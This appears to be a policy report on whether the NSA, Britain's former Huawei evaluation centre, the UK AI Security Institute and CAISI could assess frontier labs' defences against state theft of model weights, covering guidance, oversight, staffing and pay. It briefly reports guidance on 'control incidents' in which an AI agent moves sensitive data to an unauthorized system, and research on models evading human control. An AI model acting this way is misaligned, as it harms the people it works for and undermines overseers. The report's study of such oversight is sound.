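Another clause of the memorandum, Section 5(f), is closer to assessment. It required the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence to submit, within the same 120 days, standard test methods for AI in national security, including ways to verify that high-security AI systems conform to requirements. Such methods could in principle also be used at a lab, but they are for the government's own systems and may be classified.

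### What existed after the deadline

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. The NSA's news releases from late August to mid-November mention no partnership with a lab under section 4(c). They don't mention guidance under Section 6601 either, and there is no public sign of it nearly a year after Congress ordered it. Under the heading "Frontier Models", the NSA lists only a September warning about distillation and a general statement made in June with its British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts.

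The NSA may have met both obligations in secret. The law allows classified guidance, and a company might not want a foreign intelligence service to know it was getting help. But labs without cleared staff cannot use a classified document, and neither can most of the cloud providers and contractors that hold copies of the weights or the keys to them.

The agency has since confirmed some cooperation with AI labs. In a December 8 statement to Axios, it said it was working with the labs to advance research useful to national security and to defend against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement is good evidence that the NSA regards theft from labs as a present danger. It names no companies and describes no activities, so the collaboration could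 be anything from a joint attack exercise to a regular phone call.

Some of the cooperation may consist of labs helping the NSA. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes cleared specialists from Anthropic working inside the agency to help it evaluate and harden commercial models for national security use. This would give NSA staff colleagues who understand frontier models, but no view of Anthropic's own storage systems. It would also be awkward for the company's engineers to serve on a team that had to judge the company.

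### What the published guidance covers

The NSA has published or joined at least eight pieces of guidance on AI security since it founded the center. Some carry the center's name and others only the agency's.

| Date | Subject | Main audience | Bearing on theft of weights by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Building AI systems securely | Developers of any AI system | General advice |
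| April 2024 | Deploying AI systems securely | Organizations running AI that others built | Includes advice on isolating stored weights |
| May 2025 | Protecting the data used to train and run AI | Developers and users | Indirect |
| December 2025 | AI in industrial equipment | Plant operators | Little |
| March 2026 | Risks in the AI supply chain | Organizations that build or buy AI | Indirect |
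| April 2026 | Adopting AI agents carefully | Users | Little |
| September 2026 | Distillation by Chinese companies | Frontier labs | Concerns copying through a model's answers |
| October 2026 | Incidents during training and evaluation | Organizations that test AI | Concerns AI agents that misbehave |

Three of the eight are mainly about deploying or using AI, two apply to both developers and users, and three are mainly for people who build or test it. None is mainly about a state stealing weight files. That emphasis fits the center's original functions, which were mostly to help the military and its contractors adopt AI safely.

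Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* reported in 2024 that the center planned a series on topics including data security and model security. The NSA released the data guidance in May 2025, but its public lists include no guidance devoted to protecting models. According to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, the March 2026 guidance does treat models, hardware and outside services as possible sources of weakness. The risks CADE describes include corrupted training data and attacks that extract data from a model.

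The two most recent documents are the most useful to a lab. In a joint September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and, for several, listed the American models they had copied from. The agencies advised labs to look for accounts that reach maximum use immediately, to alter answers subtly for suspected copiers, and to exchange findings with cloud providers. This advice is specific, and the agencies had evidently studied the companies' methods. Equally specific NSA guidance on the theft of weight files would fill much of the gap in public standards.

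The October guidance covers what the NSA (2026) calls control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that its user did not intend. One example is an agent moving sensitive data to an unauthorized system. A lab that prepared for this would also get better at noticing a human thief who used the same route. But a state could also have the help of a bribed administrator or altered chips, which an agent under test lacks, so the preparation covers only part of a state operation.

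An assessor could not use these eight documents to judge a lab's defenses against OC5 attackers. They give no figure for an egress limit and no method for finding stray checkpoints. In 2024 RAND's researchers, working largely from interviews and published cases, gave more public detail about protecting weights than the NSA has since. The agency surely knows more than RAND about state attacks, but a lab or an outside assessor can use only what the agency is willing to share.

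### Staff and machine-learning skills

The NSA publishes no figures for the center's staff, budget or turnover, or for how many of its people have trained or operated a large model. The size of the whole agency is classified. Defense One's *NSA has 2,000 fewer people now, meeting Trump-admin goal* (2025) cites a fact sheet from the state of Maryland that put the agency's workforce at 39,000. Three people familiar with the agency told Defense One that it had shed about 2,000 people in 2025, or roughly 5 percent if the Maryland figure is right. CISA lost a larger share, about a third of its staff. Even if the NSA lost only 5 percent overall, a small team whose members can earn much more at an AI company could still have had serious losses.

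Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (2025) described leadership gaps, program cuts and offers of paid resignation at the agency, along with a government shutdown. The NSA got a confirmed director, General Josh Rudd, in March 2026. In June, a former official said that Bruce Jones, an experienced NSA leader, would run the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026). If so, the AI center has new leadership above it. None of these reports covers departures from the AI center itself.

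The center's web page claims "decades-long" expertise in AI. The NSA has used machine learning for many years, as its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has also said. But using AI to sort intercepted messages teaches an analyst little about running a cluster of many thousands of chips. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz are more cautious in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. They write that the United States is a major buyer of AI that others designed and that it "cannot replicate", though they are describing the government as a whole.

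The center must also divide its staff, however many there are, among several jobs. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from Horizon, an organization that places technical specialists in federal offices, describes the center's work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on evaluating models. The AI Security Center also lends expertise to a study of how to run commercial AI on the most secret networks. Both tasks draw on the same staff as its partnerships with labs. The June memorandum requires agencies to use special hiring and pay rules for AI specialists, but all of its orders are subject to available funds.

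In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei (2026) rates the agency's abilities higher, calling it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models. He may be right, but red-teaming a model tests what it can do, not whether someone could steal it. A team that is good at getting a model to write an exploit may never have examined the network where the model's weights are stored.

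### An assessor that also wants the models

"We want access to all the models," Kosiba told a conference after the June directives. Under an executive order from the same month, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA may therefore assess the security of labs while also being their customer and deciding which of their models the order covers.

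This could distort a verdict in either direction. The agency might go easy on a lab whose model it relies on, because an official finding of weak security could interrupt its own access to the model. Or a lab might suspect that security staff who ask where the weights are stored, and who can copy them, are also gathering that information for colleagues who want a copy.

The best reply is that the NSA's interests mostly match the labs' on this question. If the agency uses a model to find weaknesses in foreign networks, it has a strong reason to stop those countries from running the same model against the United States. It also doesn't need the weights to use a model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean a service the company controls. But it could also mean a version running inside a government environment, which would probably put another copy of the weights on a network the lab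 does not manage. The NSA would then have to protect that copy, and someone outside the NSA should check how well it does. The agency has lost valuable secrets before. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from it.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose dispute with Anthropic, one of the leading labs, makes the conflict worse. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA obtained exceptions and kept using Anthropic's models, so the two sides can evidently work together during a lawsuit. But a company's lawyers may still hesitate to disclose its defenses in full to part of the department it is suing.

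The risk that testers will see customers' conversations is more troubling when the testers work for a surveillance agency. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, and Kosiba says that people will check the NSA's use of AI against the law. Technical separation would be more convincing. Testers could work on a copy of the lab's systems with no customer data and a dummy file in place of the weights.

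Some of these problems would shrink if a civilian agency led the work. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian body should evaluate models. A civilian body could also lead security assessments. The NSA would supply methods and testers, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would deal with the lab and write the verdict. The agency that most wants the models would then no longer be the one judging their security, but the center would need staff with security clearances who could tell whether the NSA's work was sound.

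### Verdicts that outsiders cannot check

If the NSA concluded that a lab could withstand an OC5 operation, its reasons would probably be classified, since they would reveal the lab's defenses and the methods the agency had tried. The public would learn at most the conclusion. It would have to rely on the NSA's reputation, without knowing whether the testers had used the agency's best tools, how long they had worked, or how often the same team had beaten defenses it knew to be weak.

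VandeHei reports that the agency already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He could not find out why officials keep this quiet. If they also kept security verdicts quiet, labs would not have to answer publicly for failing and could not prove to customers or other governments that they had passed.

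The NSA's tests could be checked without publishing details that would help thieves. Congress's intelligence committees could receive the full results. A second team with security clearances, perhaps from the Energy Department's national laboratories, could repeat part of a test without seeing the first team's conclusions. The NSA could also publish facts that reveal little, such as the class of attacker it imitated, how long the test lasted and whether any methods were off limits. Outsiders could learn much more from a result reported this way than from a bare "pass", although the most important evidence would stay secret.

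### Trust after the cryptography request

The latest strain on trust began with research into the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected. The NSA then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the work and to confine anything further to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei adds that it is unclear whether all the companies did so.

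The NSA's statement of December 8 was partly an answer to these reports. "The NSA is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," the agency told Axios. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) treats this as pushback. The denial is narrower than it looks, because the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, as *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes. The agency could have made that request and still believed that it was not slowing technology in general.

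VandeHei writes that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. If that is right, doubts about the labs' security helped produce a request to stop valuable research. A lab could reasonably conclude that the more weaknesses the NSA finds in its defenses, the more of its research the agency may want to restrict. That would give the lab a reason to keep testers away from its least secure systems, which most need testing.

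However, the companies took their findings to the government themselves, and the secret held for months, which suggests a fair amount of trust. VandeHei calls the agency's actions "smart, proactive thinking". The request was also not binding, at least formally, and a lab that thinks a theft is imminent may prefer a difficult partner to none.

Clear rules on how the NSA may use its findings would help more than goodwill. Companies that give security information to CISA can get legal protection against its use in regulation. Neither Section 6601 nor the partnership clause of NSPM-11 contains a similar rule for what the NSA learns inside a lab. Before the first test, the NSA and the lab could agree in writing who will see the results, which decisions they may affect and how long the lab has to fix a weakness. The NSA should still be able to warn the president about an urgent danger, so it could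 not promise a lab that a bad result would have no consequences.

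## Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment

The NSA has published no assessment of an AI lab's security, so outsiders can't tell how reliable such an assessment would be. British intelligence has a longer public record, though with a different kind of company. From 2010, security-cleared specialists at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury examined equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications supplier. From 2015, a board chaired by an intelligence official published annual reports on their findings.

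### Who paid, who hired and who set the work

British phone and broadband companies used a lot of Huawei equipment, and the government wanted to manage the risk. Huawei opened the centre in November 2010 under an agreement with the government. Its British subsidiary owned the centre, employed the staff and paid for the work from a budget that Huawei and the centre agreed each year. The premises met the government's standards for a secure facility, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015).

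The government controlled other parts of the arrangement. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored the staff's security clearances, which were at the level required in the intelligence services. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over this role. Each year the NCSC, the phone companies and the centre set priorities together, and an NCSC technical director approved the program. GCHQ and Huawei jointly chose the centre's director. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016), Huawei drafted the job specification, a GCHQ official chaired the interviews, and Huawei ratified the appointment of David Pollington, who came from Microsoft.

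The Oversight Board began work in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it for most of its existence, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Its members included government officials and security chiefs from BT and Vodafone. It worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in a dispute. The government also paid Ernst & Young to audit each year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

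The specialists had unusually deep access. Huawei was supposed to deliver source code, the human-readable form of a program, within 30 days of a request and hardware within 12 weeks. The centre could set up copies of the phone companies' networks and test the equipment in them. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, the NCSC picked a common software component and had it looked up in Huawei's live development database. Huawei's presentation had described an orderly process, but according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the search turned up an unmanageable number of permitted versions, some with known flaws.

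The centre struggled to find staff. It had 30 people at the time of the 2016 report. Between April and December 2015 it received 359 applications and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one then withdrew. Recruitment agencies put forward another 67 candidates who did not meet the basic requirements for clearance. Vetting typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. Three recruits failed vetting in 2017 after they had started work, and one did in 2018. Six resignations reduced the staff to 34 at one point, but the centre had 39 by the end of 2019.

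### Matching the shipped software to the inspected code

In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government that the centre had provided assurance that any national security risks from Huawei's role in critical networks were "sufficiently mitigated". The board reached the same conclusion in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). But the centre had not established that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks.

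Engineers use a compiler and other tools to turn source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that runs on the equipment. Inspectors prefer to read source code because binaries are much harder to understand. Their findings apply to the equipment only if its binary was built from that code. To check this, the centre wanted to build each product itself and compare the result with the version Huawei shipped. The files could differ, but someone had to be able to explain every difference, a standard the Board calls "binary equivalence".

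The centre first tried it in 2011 but could not succeed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters was extracting and sending only the source code for the features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it the following year, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The specialists had therefore been working from incomplete code for years when the Board gave its favorable verdict in 2016.

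The centre still could not reproduce Huawei's products, even with the full code. The computers Huawei used to build software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some tools could produce different results from the same input, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre had reported many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time.

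The HCSEC Oversight Board lowered its verdict to "only limited assurance" in its *Annual Report 2018* (2018). By then Huawei and the centre had built one product repeatably, but it later emerged that no British operator could use that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

| Year of the work | Product evaluations completed | Software matched to source code | The Board's verdict |
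|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Checks on four trial products unfinished | Only limited assurance, with no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds | Only limited assurance, with limited progress |
| 2020 | 24, during the pandemic | Eight builds | Known problems mostly on track, but no overall improvement in quality |

### What the specialists found

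The 2018 verdict also reflected a problem with third-party software. Some Huawei equipment ran on another company's operating system. Long-term support for that system would end in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep the equipment in service for longer. The NCSC noticed this in September 2017, almost seven years after the centre opened.

The HCSEC Oversight Board was much harsher in its 2019 report, where it wrote of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies in 2018. It had also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. Huawei had cut this to six copies in the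 newer software, which still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

Some of the code was also misleading. Programmers had redefined a safe function for copying memory so that it ran an unsafe one, and an inspector who saw the safe name might not check further. The Board thought developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it, but the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference.

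Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. The Board described this as an initial budget for unspecified activities. It wanted to see lasting improvement across several versions of several products, because Huawei had made similar promises since 2012 without visible results.

In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and British operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "extraordinary action". Huawei fixed the flaws, but the fix added a command that switched off other layers of protection. Huawei also got eight builds to match, but through a special project for Britain. Its normal development process still did not produce matching builds, so the NCSC doubted the improvement would last.

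A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) credited Huawei with fixing every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020. The Board still saw no overall improvement in quality.

### Why finding faults was easier than ruling them out

A specialist can prove that a product has a fault by finding one unsafe function, but to vouch for the product, the centre would have needed complete source code, a binary that matched it and a thorough examination of every version in use. In 2019, four British operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyze each one. Even then, a good result would not have applied to the next release if Huawei's development process was unreliable.

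The number of faults found did not show how many remained. The centre found significantly more in 2019 than in 2018. The NCSC attributed the increase to the centre's growing skill and to some especially badly written components, not to a decline in Huawei's products. For the same reason, a fall in the number would not have proved that the products had become safer.

Two teams searching separately could give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose each team finds 100 flaws in the same product, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found a fifth of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about a fifth of all flaws, which puts the total at around 500. Together the teams have found 180, leaving about 320. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws. A state attacker may know some of the harder ones.

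The Board also explained that "limited assurance" referred to whether the centre's work could support the management of Huawei's risks in the long term, not to how secure Britain's networks were at the time. Even limited assurance was possible only because the centre understood the defects well enough for the NCSC to tell Huawei how to fix them in an emergency. The NCSC did this once in 2019.

Huawei (2019) responded that the 2019 report confirmed that its technology had no "backdoors", meaning deliberately hidden ways in. That conclusion was much broader than the NCSC's, which covered only the defects that the centre had found. The NCSC could not rule out a backdoor in software that it had been unable to match to inspected code. An AI lab would have the same incentive to present a narrow finding as a general endorsement of its security, so an assessor should state prominently what it did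 not examine.

### What carries over to AI labs

The centre judged the engineering quality of a supplier's products, whereas an assessor of weight security has to judge whether a company's live systems, staff and buildings would stop a thief. Specialists could take a base station to Banbury and attack it without affecting anyone's phone service, but they could not do this with an AI lab's training cluster. The centre also did not have to find out whether a foreign intelligence service had bribed one of Huawei's engineers. The phone companies, the regulator, a government department and the NCSC were responsible for the security of the live networks.

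At an AI lab, the closest technical parallel is the software that handles the weights. The SL5 draft requires signatures on approved programs, but a signature would not prove that a program was built from the source code an assessor read. A lab would therefore need builds that the assessor can reproduce. The NCSC regards reproducible builds as a normal by-product of modern software engineering, so a well-run lab may find them easier to produce than Huawei did. An assessor could also test some equipment away from the lab, such as the device that enforces an egress limit.

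In 2018, the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and three larger studies of products within an operator's network. If three frontier labs each needed a team of that size, the government would have to find 114 cleared specialists, more than the estimated 97 cybersecurity advisers CISA has for the whole United States. Labs have fewer products than Huawei but change their systems faster, so they could need larger or smaller teams.

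The work was also slow. British officials first demanded that Huawei keep proper track of its code and build tools in 2010, and problems remained in 2019. The NCSC aimed for the centre to examine each relevant product at least once every two years. In that time, a lab might replace its model and much of the infrastructure around it. Late deliveries would also matter more at a lab. In 2020, Huawei was late with six of the centre's nine hardware requests. The Board was satisfied that this did not affect the centre's work, but an assessor who waited 12 weeks to examine a lab's new storage system could miss a theft. A resident team with permanent access to logs and configuration files would suit a lab better than a team that had to request what it needed.

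Huawei's ownership of the centre caused difficulties despite the audits. Ernst & Young found that three of the centre's reports, all on low-impact issues, had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the phone companies formally received them. In 2020, a contract issue limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine. Because the centre was part of Huawei, American sanctions on the company also applied to it and made some testing tools harder to obtain. Huawei and the NCSC had to move the centre into a separate company in November 2020. A lab's disputes with a government could likewise disrupt the work of an assessor that belonged to the lab.

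An AI lab might have less reason to cooperate than Huawei did. Huawei wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain despite the government's wariness, which is presumably why it paid for the centre and opened its code to inspection. An American lab does not need a favorable security report to sell its models at home. But a lab and its government both want to keep foreign spies away from the weights, whereas Britain was partly worried about Huawei itself.

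Governments could copy the centre's public reporting more easily than the rest of the arrangement. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's analysis, called the Board's 2019 report the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's products by any national government up to then. The Board published its full analysis without a confidential annex, and its members, including Huawei's executives, approved the report unanimously. The centre sent details of individual flaws to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei. In 2019 it delayed giving Huawei full details in at least one case of national significance, so that Britain could protect itself first. A public report on an AI lab would have to leave out where the weights are stored, but it could describe the quality of the lab's engineering and whether the lab had kept earlier promises. A government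 may be more reluctant to publish such criticism of one of its own leading companies than of a foreign one.

### Two readings of the record

On an optimistic reading, the centre shows that a state can build deep expertise in one company's technology. It developed its own tools, traced faults to their causes and gave phone companies information they could act on. The NCSC called its researchers "world-class" year after year. *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a post on the software engineering blog *The Shape of Code*, questioned that description ("World class at what?") and added that the centre reportedly had good mathematicians but struggled to attract good software engineers. That is hearsay, but the NCSC was not a neutral judge, since it approved the centre's program and the NCSC's head chaired the Board. Ernst & Young's audit did not cover technical competence.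 Huawei's response is better evidence of the centre's expertise, since the company accepted the criticism in 2018 and repaired the flaws that the centre reported in 2020.

On a pessimistic reading, even this expertise was not enough to certify the equipment as safe. The NCSC blamed Huawei's engineering rather than the centre, so a company with orderly code might have received a better verdict. But the Board also noted that matching a binary to its source code does not show whether the software is well made or secure. Outside events could also undo the centre's work. When American sanctions forced Huawei to replace components, the NCSC feared it could no longer provide enough assurance for some products and advised operators to stop buying them. In July 2020 the government announced that Huawei equipment would be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

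The record supports both readings, but the change in the Board's verdict between 2016 and 2018 favors the pessimistic one. The Board was most confident when the centre had only part of the code, and became less confident as it learned more. By 2016 the centre had already been examining Huawei's products for five years, so an assessor with only a few months at a frontier lab would have even less reason to trust a good first result.

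## Recruiting machine-learning specialists into government

The Huawei centre in Banbury took years to build a team of about 40 people. An assessor of AI labs would also need people who know how companies train, store and serve large models, and private employers compete hard to hire such people. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have hired some.

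### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, launched in 2023 as a research organization inside the government, had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year by June 2026. Its leaders had worked in the kinds of places where an assessor of AI labs would want to recruit. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist and the research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute is due to receive another £120 million for testing and research, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

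The AI Security Institute pays well by civil service standards because it adds a large allowance to the normal salary. Its July 2026 job advertisement, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, offers between £65,000 and £145,000 depending on level. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base salary, so it is worth about £21,600 a year at that level.

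The institute had to bend rules on hiring as well as pay. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, describes a pilot of "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire faster while still meeting interview and oversight standards. He thinks some well-meant civil service practices made recruitment harder. Hiding applicants' names or giving every candidate the same panel interview can make it hard to recognize someone with a rare technical skill. He also says that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff.

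The institute has had more trouble keeping its leaders. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the institute was inviting interest in the job of research director. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist in June, but by November the institute's careers page described him as a former chief scientist. At the end of that month, de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors, so Beaumont's interim term had evidently ended.

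If an eight-month assessment of a lab had begun in June, most of the leaders who approved it would already have left. Losing engineers would affect the quality of the work more, but the leaders' departures don't show how many engineers have left.

### CAISI

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's NIST. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most writing about it uses the older name. There appears to be no current public headcount, though NIST describes the center's teams as small. The center has offices in Washington and San Francisco, so engineers can join without leaving San Francisco, where many AI companies are based.

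The agency has a good reputation for its size. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, observers widely think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including a former head of alignment at OpenAI. The reputation is hearsay, but the OpenAI hire shows that at least one senior person from a frontier lab was willing to work there.

CAISI has lost its leaders even faster than the British institute. In April the White House fired a leader of the agency who had come from Anthropic, according to press reports cited in a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) to the Commerce Department. Chris Fall then ran the agency for three months before resigning in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October the administration was planning to move three more senior officials to the White House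 (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official said the move would bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions about AI. It could give them more influence, but could also leave a small agency with fewer experienced people to run its tests.

The two bodies also differ in funding. A bipartisan bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the agency needs at least $84 million a year for the AI-readiness tasks the administration has given it. Britain already spends roughly that much on its institute, whose £66 million is about $86 million at an assumed $1.30 to the pound.

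### Models tested, vaults not inspected

Both bodies mainly test what AI models can do. The British institute's research areas include whether models can help with cyberattacks, whether their safeguards prevent misuse, and whether they could evade human control. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the institute measures the capabilities of advanced AI and had found many vulnerabilities in the models it tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

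CAISI's formal role is similar. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary guidelines for securing AI systems, assessments of foreign models, and unclassified tests of models for dangers such as help with chemical weapons. CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI cover testing models before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported in May.

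There is no public evidence that either body has assessed whether a lab could prevent the theft of its weights. CAISI's stated work comes closer to this. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed "Protect U.S. AI from adversaries" among its focus areas, and CAISI presented a security framework at NIST's July workshop. But helping to write a standard is different from checking whether a lab meets it, and CAISI's list of duties does not include inspecting a company's storage systems, vetting its staff or attacking its network.

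A model evaluator can work through a connection that the lab controls without learning which machines hold the weights, but someone assessing the security of the weights needs to know which machines those are. The labs' willingness to let officials test models is therefore weak evidence that they would let the same officials examine their defenses.

Some of the institute's staff still have closely related skills. In July it advertised for engineers to work on signed software, attestation, encryption keys and the separation of networks, all of which appear in the SL5 draft. They were to protect the institute's own systems, where it tests companies' unreleased models. According to the advertisement, applicants don't need to be career security specialists and can deepen their knowledge on the job. The institute evidently expects to train people in whichever skills they lack, because it can't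 count on finding people who already have both sets.

### American hiring schemes

The US government has several programs that could supply specialists to a body that assesses these defenses. For most of them, it is much easier to find goals than figures on how many people are working.

The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, has the oldest of these hiring systems. Its cyber talent system, which pays people by skill instead of job grade, opened in November 2021, seven years after Congress authorized it. The department planned to hire 150 people through it in the first year. Even if it had met that target, the hires would have been cybersecurity staff for the department's ordinary work.

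Audits give little idea of whether schemes like this succeed. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) examined 23 civilian departments and agencies. Of these, 22 made special efforts to recruit, train or keep cyber staff, but only nine had evaluated any aspect of the costs, benefits or performance of those efforts. An earlier audit of five departments, including Homeland Security, found that none had checked whether its attempts to deal with problems such as recruitment and retention were working.

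The agencies could not even count their cyber staff reliably. They reported at least 63,934 employees, costing $9.3 billion a year, and 4,151 contractors, costing $5.2 billion. That is a plausible $145,000 or so per employee, but about $1.25 million per contractor, which is too high to be believable. Most likely, the agencies knew much of what they spent on contractors but not how many people the money paid for. GAO calls the figures incomplete and unreliable. With records this poor, the government could not easily find out how many of its staff have worked on a large training cluster.

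The Office of Personnel Management launched Tech Force in 2025 to place technologists in federal agencies for limited terms, with an initial goal of about 1,000 people. A June 2026 executive order told the office to expand cybersecurity hiring through the program, according to Horizon. A large intake would help agencies that need to modernize software or patch their networks. But it is unclear from the total how many recruits could judge an egress limit, and a body that assesses defenses against weight theft would have to compete for them with every other agency in the program.

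Besides its special pay and hiring rules for AI specialists, the June memorandum NSPM-11 creates an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes the reserve's members as top experts from outside government but doesn't state how many there will be. Horizon adds that the government would vet these experts in advance and call on them when needed.

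A reserve of vetted specialists could suit lab assessments well, because an assessing body may need a chip-security specialist for only a few weeks at each lab, and a reservist could start without months of waiting. The difficulty is that many of the best candidates work for the labs or their suppliers.

Horizon runs its own program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for experienced technical and policy specialists. It announced the fellowship in June and said placements would begin as soon as possible. There appears to be no public count of how many people the fellowship or the reserve had placed by late 2026. Fellowships can bypass slow federal hiring, but fellows do whatever work the host office needs. If no office is responsible for assessing labs' defenses, even an ideal fellow will be given other work.

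CAISI has also looked beyond ordinary federal jobs. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements among its options. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the agency should attract talented people for "tours of duty" and that doing so would take resources.

### What the jobs pay

Federal pay scales top out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, which calls this a fraction of what industry offers even to median AI talent. In 2025, Anthropic advertised salaries of roughly $300,000 to $400,000, plus shares, for experienced security and infrastructure engineers, the people an assessor would need most. Their salaries would have been lower in government even at the top of the federal scale, and most federal employees earn much less than the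 maximum.

The British institute's highest advertised salary, £145,000, is about $190,000 at the same assumed exchange rate. The institute has still hired more than 100 technical staff, so paying less than the American ceiling doesn't necessarily prevent a government from hiring a capable team. The comparison is limited because engineers generally earn less in London than in San Francisco, and many of the institute's staff came from universities and nonprofits. A data-center engineer with no interest in research may also be harder to attract than a scientist who wants early access to unreleased models.

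Raising pay for one small team would not cost much by government standards. Paying 64 specialists $500,000 each instead of $250,000 would add $16 million a year. That is less than a fifth of the British institute's annual budget, but 80 percent of the $20 million that the House bill provides for CAISI. The raise would also require an exception to the federal pay limits. Colleagues doing other important work would notice the difference in pay, and Congress might reasonably ask why someone who inspects an AI lab should earn twice as much as someone who defends a power grid.

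### Clearances, conflicts and short tours

Citizenship rules reduce the number of candidates regardless of pay. CAISI requires its employees to be US citizens, although AI labs recruit worldwide. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas.

That openness causes problems when the work involves secrets. The July advertisement requires a mid-level security clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. The highest level usually requires more than ten years, according to the AI Security Institute. Wallich says that such rules can prevent experts without a long history in the country from sharing what they know in classified settings. It is also a problem for an assessment if machine-learning engineers can't be told how a foreign service would attack the system they understand because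 they lack a clearance.

Vetting also takes time. If a specialist comes for two years but waits six months for a clearance, as is usual in Banbury, they have 18 months left, enough for two eight-month assessments. If the government vets the specialist before they start, they can complete three.

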